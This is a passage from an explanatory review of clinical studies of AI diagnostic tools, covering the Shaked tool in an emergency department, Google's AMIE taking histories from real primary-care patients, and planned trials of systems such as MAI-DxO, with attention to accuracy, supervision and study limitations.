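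Yesil's explanation that fatigue caused the decline is plausible, but hours on shift are only an indirect measure of fatigue. The department may also get busier as the shift goes on, leaving less time for optional software. Or doctors may spend their later hours on patients whose workups are already well advanced, when a list of possible diagnoses is less useful. The fall over the four weeks could have a separate cause, such as the novelty wearing off. Whatever the cause, the tool can't help doctors catch missed diagnoses if they don't open it.

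Doctors still used it sometimes, and the odds that they would were about three times as high when the decision involved a radiology consultation. That may be sensible, if those were the decisions where a second opinion was worth the time.

This study measured what clinicians did and how patients moved through the department, which makes it more relevant to emergency care than a study of graded answers. Shaked made no detectable difference to patient flow. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter in the unit with Shaked, but that difference could be due to chance.

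Three months earlier, the developers had made much stronger claims. According to Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026), they said Shaked had cut admission time by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. Admission time and length of stay are different measures, so both accounts could be accurate. The published comparison is still better evidence because it included a second unit working at the same time.

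The safety results are reassuring but limited. A suggestion can be appropriate and still omit a dangerous diagnosis, and the 100 outputs probably covered only a few patients with a condition such as a torn aorta. The absence of adverse events also reflects the care of the doctors, who made the decisions and often didn't consult the tool. Comparing two units also can't fully separate the effect of the software from other differences between them. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, showed that randomised trials are possible in working clinics by testing an LLM tool in 16 Kenyan facilities. A trial in emergency departments would need many more patients than the Rambam study to detect a change in deaths or missed diagnoses.

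### AMIE with real patients

AMIE had done well at choosing tests for invented patients. In October 2026, *The Lancet* published the first study of AMIE with real patients. Schaekermann (2026) announced it for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The preprint, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), describes the study in detail. Google's parent company funded the work.

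The study took place in 2025 at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients with an urgent appointment typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days beforehand. AMIE, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, took a history and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. One hundred patients completed the conversation, and 98 of them attended their appointment.

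A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it for a risk of harm to someone, serious distress, potentially harmful advice, or a request from the patient. None of the 100 conversations needed to be stopped, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still plausibly be about 3%.

The supervisors sometimes stepped in to correct or add something. The preprint reports three interventions, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports up to six. In one case, AMIE had mistaken the date of a past operation for a future one. In another, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor asked more about the symptoms to check for a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. An emergency department would need AMIE to do the kind of work in the last two cases by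 itself.

The study tested how well AMIE took patient histories and listed possible causes. Three physicians reviewed each patient's record eight weeks later and agreed on a final diagnosis. AMIE had put that diagnosis, or something very close to it, first in 56% of cases, in its top three in 75%, and somewhere in its list of up to seven in 90%.

These are good results for a system that couldn't examine patients or see their medical records. But AMIE may have influenced some of the final diagnoses it was scored against. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which often rested on the judgement of a doctor who may have read AMIE's suggestions before the visit. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, though still high, in the 46 cases that a test had confirmed. This could be because AMIE influenced the diagnoses in the other cases, or because the cases confirmed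 by a test were harder.

Other physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinic's own doctors, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and better value for money. The doctors had an advantage because they had met the patient and could read AMIE's transcript. The researchers cut both lists of diagnoses to the same length, usually by shortening AMIE's. This helped hide who had written each list, but it removed both AMIE's less relevant suggestions and any useful ones near the end.

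AMIE's stated confidence rose during the conversations, but higher confidence wasn't associated with better accuracy. In the conversations where AMIE ended up wrong, further questions didn't improve its list of diagnoses. The researchers compare this to premature closure in doctors.

The study's evidence about what clinicians did comes only from their own reports. In 57% of the 44 surveys completed by doctors who had looked at AMIE's output, the doctor said it had probably or definitely changed what they did during the visit. In another 16 surveys, the doctor had not had a chance to read it. The study had no comparison group of patients who didn't use AMIE, so it can't show whether anyone got better care or recovered sooner.

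The study's largest limitation for emergency medicine is its choice of patients. Clinic staff had screened out anyone who seemed to need emergency care, and the study also excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. No participant was sent on to an emergency department. The results therefore can't show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who should go there immediately, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues acknowledge. Participants also had to use a computer rather than a phone, and were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

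### The next studies

Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger test, planned in partnership with Included Health, an American healthcare provider. A randomised study can supply the comparison group that the Boston study lacked, but virtual care is very different from care in an emergency department.

Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO with emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the same medical center that tested AMIE, according to 字母榜. The test will examine whether the system can help decide who needs care first. Patients will interact with it themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with doctors' independent assessments. Microsoft had published no results when it announced the plan in October 2026.

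An earlier study, *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients*, used a similar design. It enrolled 32 adults in early 2024 and compared the model with their doctors on taking a history, listing diagnoses, recommending tests and deciding on disposition. These tasks cover most of the workup, but 32 patients are far too few to measure how often a model misses something dangerous.

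Microsoft's study, unlike AMIE's, could include seriously ill patients. But agreement with doctors is again an imperfect standard. If the model and the doctor are both wrong that a patient can safely wait, their agreement will count as a success unless the researchers check what happened to the patient afterwards.
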